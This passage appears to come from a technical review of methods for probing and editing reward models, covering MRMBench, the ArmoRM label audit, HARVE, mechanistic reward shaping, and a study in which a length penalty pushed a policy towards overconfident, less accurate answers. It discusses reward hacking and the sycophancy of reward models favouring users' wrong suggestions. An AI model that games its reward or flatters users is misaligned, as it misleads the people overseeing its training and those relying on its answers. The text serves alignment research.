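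| Model | Easy, average | Hard, average | Easy, complexity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-Llama-3.1, 8B | 79.6% | 67.0% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct, 8B (baseline) | 75.2% | 62.0% | 89.1% |
| Eurus-RM, 7B | 78.4% | 66.1% | 90.9% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 76.2% | 50.2% | 90.9% |
| GPM-Gemma, 2B | 74.6% | 62.4% | 90.9% |
| RM-Gemma, 2B | 74.4% | 44.4% | 90.9% |

No model did best on every task. The best reward model was only 4 to 5 points ahead of the baseline with the same backbone. The paper's discussion describes this baseline as a model without large-scale preference training, but another sentence describes the baselines as trained reward models. If the discussion is right, most of what the probes detect was already in the backbone before preference training.

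The complexity scores in the last column are suspicious because five reward models with different backbones, including one not shown here, all scored exactly 90.9%. This would happen if about 91% of the test responses had the same label and the classifiers gave every response that label. In that case, high accuracy wouldn't even show that the feature is present.

The researchers also checked whether MRMBench predicts the results of policy training. They trained ten reward models, using two Llama backbones and between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons, and used PPO to optimize the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each. On all six tasks, probe accuracy on the hard version correlated with the policy's win rate at above 0.8. But the ten models differed only in backbone and amount of data, and more data probably improves both measures. The correlation could be much weaker among reward models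 with different designs.

A second method, inference-time probing, estimates how far to trust a single score. The researchers grouped the hidden states of labelled responses into clusters for each task and computed each cluster's centre. During PPO, they measured the distance from each new response's hidden state to the nearest centre and dropped responses farther than 140 from the update. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to the comparison answers 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.4% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when the researchers dropped the same number of responses at random.

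The paper interprets a small distance as a sign that the score relies on that preference. But the distance doesn't involve $w$, so two reward models with the same backbone and opposite heads would give identical distances. The distance is better understood as a test of whether a response resembles familiar data, which is still useful during policy training. The win rates come from real policy training, but with only one reward model, one threshold and one training seed.

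### Do ArmoRM's labels match its scores?

Each of the 19 scores in the reward model ArmoRM already has a label, which seems to make probing unnecessary. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* describes fitting these scores as linear probing. A 2026 forum post reports four analyses that test whether the labels are accurate.

The first analysis measured the correlations between scores on 1,600 responses and found 25 pairs above 0.7. The second trained probes to predict whether each score was above its median, and they were right 74–92% of the time. This result means little because each score is a weighted sum of the same hidden state, so a linear probe is bound to do well. The third compared the scores' weights and found them nearly perpendicular. Overlap between weights explained only 28% of the variation in the correlations, so most of that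 variation presumably comes from the hidden states.

The fourth analysis checked each score against human judgements. With 65% accuracy as the threshold, one of the 19 scores predicted which response people chose in 800 ordinary preference pairs, but 17 did on RewardBench. This doesn't quite test whether each score matches its label, because a perfect measure of verbosity would fail whenever people preferred shorter answers.

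A better test used pairs in which human ratings differed by at least 2 points on one quality and by at most 1 on the others. The verbosity score was higher for the more verbose response in 95% of pairs, and the complexity score was higher for the more complex one in 86%, though there were only 35 pairs for complexity. The scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence were higher for the response that people rated higher on that quality in only 65–67% of pairs.

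A more basic problem is that the audit apparently uses the wrong names for some scores. It reports results for "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", none of which are on ArmoRM's published list of objectives. The five names in the targeted test are on the list. For those, the evidence suggests that ArmoRM measures verbosity and complexity well but only roughly measures the qualities a builder cares about more.

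### Removing a direction from the score

Once researchers have a direction $p$ of length 1 that they want the reward model to ignore, they can subtract it from the hidden state or from the head. With a linear head the two are equivalent:

$$w \cdot \bigl(h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p\bigr) = \bigl(w - \alpha\,(p \cdot w)\,p\bigr) \cdot h$$

At strength $\alpha = 1$, moving the hidden state along $p$ no longer changes the score. Above 1, the effect reverses. If moving one unit along $p$ originally added 0.4 points, it subtracts 0.1 at $\alpha = 1.25$ and 0.6 at $\alpha = 2.5$.

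Removing a contaminated direction damages the reward head even at $\alpha = 1$. For example, removing the contaminated formality direction, (1, 2), from $w = (1, 0)$ leaves (0.8, −0.4). The head previously gave formality no weight but now penalizes it, so a policy can earn reward by writing casually.

HARVE, which Liu and colleagues introduced alongside RewardHackBench in June 2026, removes several directions at once. For each reward model, they chose the three or four kinds of flaw that it handled worst, with about 20 training pairs for each. They kept the pairs in which the model scored the flawed response higher, and averaged the shift in hidden state from the sound response to the flawed one:

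$$v_k \propto \sum_{i \in F_k}\bigl(h_i^{\text{flawed}} - h_i^{\text{sound}}\bigr), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\,UU^\top w$$

Here $F_k$ is the set of pairs of kind $k$ that the model got wrong, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions that span the $v_k$. The edit needs no further training.

In every pair that fools the model, the shift points towards higher reward by definition, so the averaged direction must have a positive cosine with $w$. Keeping only these pairs guarantees there is something to remove, but it leaves little data, and some directions are averaged from only three pairs.

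The next table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly before and after the edit. "Targeted" covers new pairs with the kinds of flaw used to find the directions, and "Other" covers pairs with the remaining kinds in RewardHackBench.

| Reward model | α | Targeted | Other | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5% | 73.1 → 77.5% | 56.9 → 62.0% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9% | 74.2 → 75.4% | 59.6 → 59.5% |
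| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9% | 84.8 → 84.4% | 53.0 → 56.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4% | 85.5 → 86.5% | 69.4 → 70.9% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3% | 72.3 → 76.5% | 44.4 → 65.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0% | 75.7 → 76.6% | 50.5 → 54.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4% | 91.2 → 89.6% | 54.7 → 61.2% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4% | 82.8 → 80.9% | 62.7 → 63.8% |

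The targeted gains are large, averaging 24 points across these rows, although the paper's text gives 21.1. HARVE also did better on the targeted flaws than fine-tuning each model on the same pairs mixed with general comparisons. But the fine-tuning used fewer than 1,000 pairs in total, which makes it a fairly weak baseline.

The text also states that all eight models improved on the other flaws, but three got slightly worse. Some losses within single categories were larger. The GRM model's accuracy on RM-Bench mathematics fell from 36% to 29%, and the smallest Skywork model's accuracy on code fell from 44% to 37%. Liu and colleagues consulted RM-Bench when choosing $\alpha$, and they report results only for its hard comparisons. HARVE may therefore lower accuracy on easy comparisons, as the penalty that Hong and colleagues tested did, without the reported results showing it.

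Every selected value of $\alpha$ is above 1, so the edited models now penalize the directions they used to reward, instead of ignoring them. RM-Mistral penalizes them more strongly than it used to reward them. This helps on fixed pairs, because the flawed response is always further along the direction. But a policy in training could move the opposite way. If a direction represents missing caveats, for example, the policy might earn reward by adding unnecessary ones.

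### Treating biases one at a time

In *One Bias After Another* (March 2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues applied the same operation to individual biases in five reward models and called it mechanistic reward shaping. They usually set $\alpha$ to 1 and built each direction from responses that differed, as far as possible, in only one respect.

The length test compared short and long correct answers to the same arithmetic problems. An older reward model scored the long ones higher. Several newer ones, trained to resist length bias, penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing the length direction narrowed the score gap in both cases.

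Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The edited models preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had ranked wrongly, which is roughly what a user would want. The edit also reduced the preference for particular positions in a list of options, though not in all five models.

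The right strength, $\alpha$, varied between models, and a value that repaired one could erase useful information from another. In a related test, Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the statement of confidence a reward model preferred and whether its chosen answer was correct. For one Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at $\alpha = 1$ but fell to 0.01 at $\alpha = 1.5$. For another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at $\alpha = 1$.

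Removing all three biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues treat a loss within 5 points as no worse than before. That margin is generous, because only about 5 points separate the benchmark's top five models.

On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer, they favored a user's wrong suggestion 24–63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this sycophancy without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. If the hidden state represents agreement in the same way whether the user is right or wrong, no change to a linear head can separate the two cases. Fein and colleagues also found that scores were weakly correlated with how much a response resembled the writing of particular language models, and they think that removing a single direction could not eliminate this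 bias.

### What optimization finds after a repair

Liu and colleagues state that they did not use their edited models in RLHF or any other optimization, so all the evidence for HARVE comes from fixed pairs. Fein and colleagues used their length edit to choose the best of 64 responses. On 512 general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Length-corrected win rates improved for four of the five reward models. On arithmetic problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Choosing the best of 64 is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats. Neither team trained a policy against an edited model, and *reward-lens* lists as an open question whether such edits carry over to reinforcement learning.

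Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show what could go wrong. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. They ran four seeds at each of three penalty strengths:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
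| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty controlled length as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate, and its stated confidence became a less reliable sign of whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so testing only with those questions would not have revealed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization moved from length to confidence, but the policy may simply have dropped hedges because they use tokens. Either way, suppressing one bias made another worse. The experiment used a length penalty rather than an edit to the head, so it suggests a risk for HARVE and mechanistic reward shaping but doesn't test either method.

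They also prove that results on a fixed test set can't rule out this kind of failure. They construct four cases with the same reward model, repair and test responses, but different starting policies. After optimization, one policy improves without picking up a new bias, one improves but picks up a new bias, one picks up a new bias without improving, and one gets worse without picking up a new bias. Every score on the test set is identical in all four cases, even if the researcher knows the true quality of each test response. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

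Few researchers have adequately tested whether repairing a biased reward improves a policy's true quality without making other biases worse. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs. Twelve reported better results from the optimized policy but didn't adequately track whether other biases had grown, and five showed true quality falling in at least one setting. The other 13 didn't measure the effect on a policy's true quality.

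A policy trained against an edited reward model could still exploit it in several ways. HARVE removes at most four directions from hidden states with 1,024 to 6,144 dimensions, and the reward head still uses all the others. The researchers also estimated each direction from at most a few dozen texts, and the same flaw may move the hidden state in a different direction when the policy writes about a new subject or in a new style.

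Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two starting policies against the repaired reward model, using best-of-n or a short training run. The researcher should track true quality as well as length, confidence and sycophancy, even those the repair did not target. These measurements can only reveal a shift to a bias that is being tracked, so someone should also read the highest-scoring responses.
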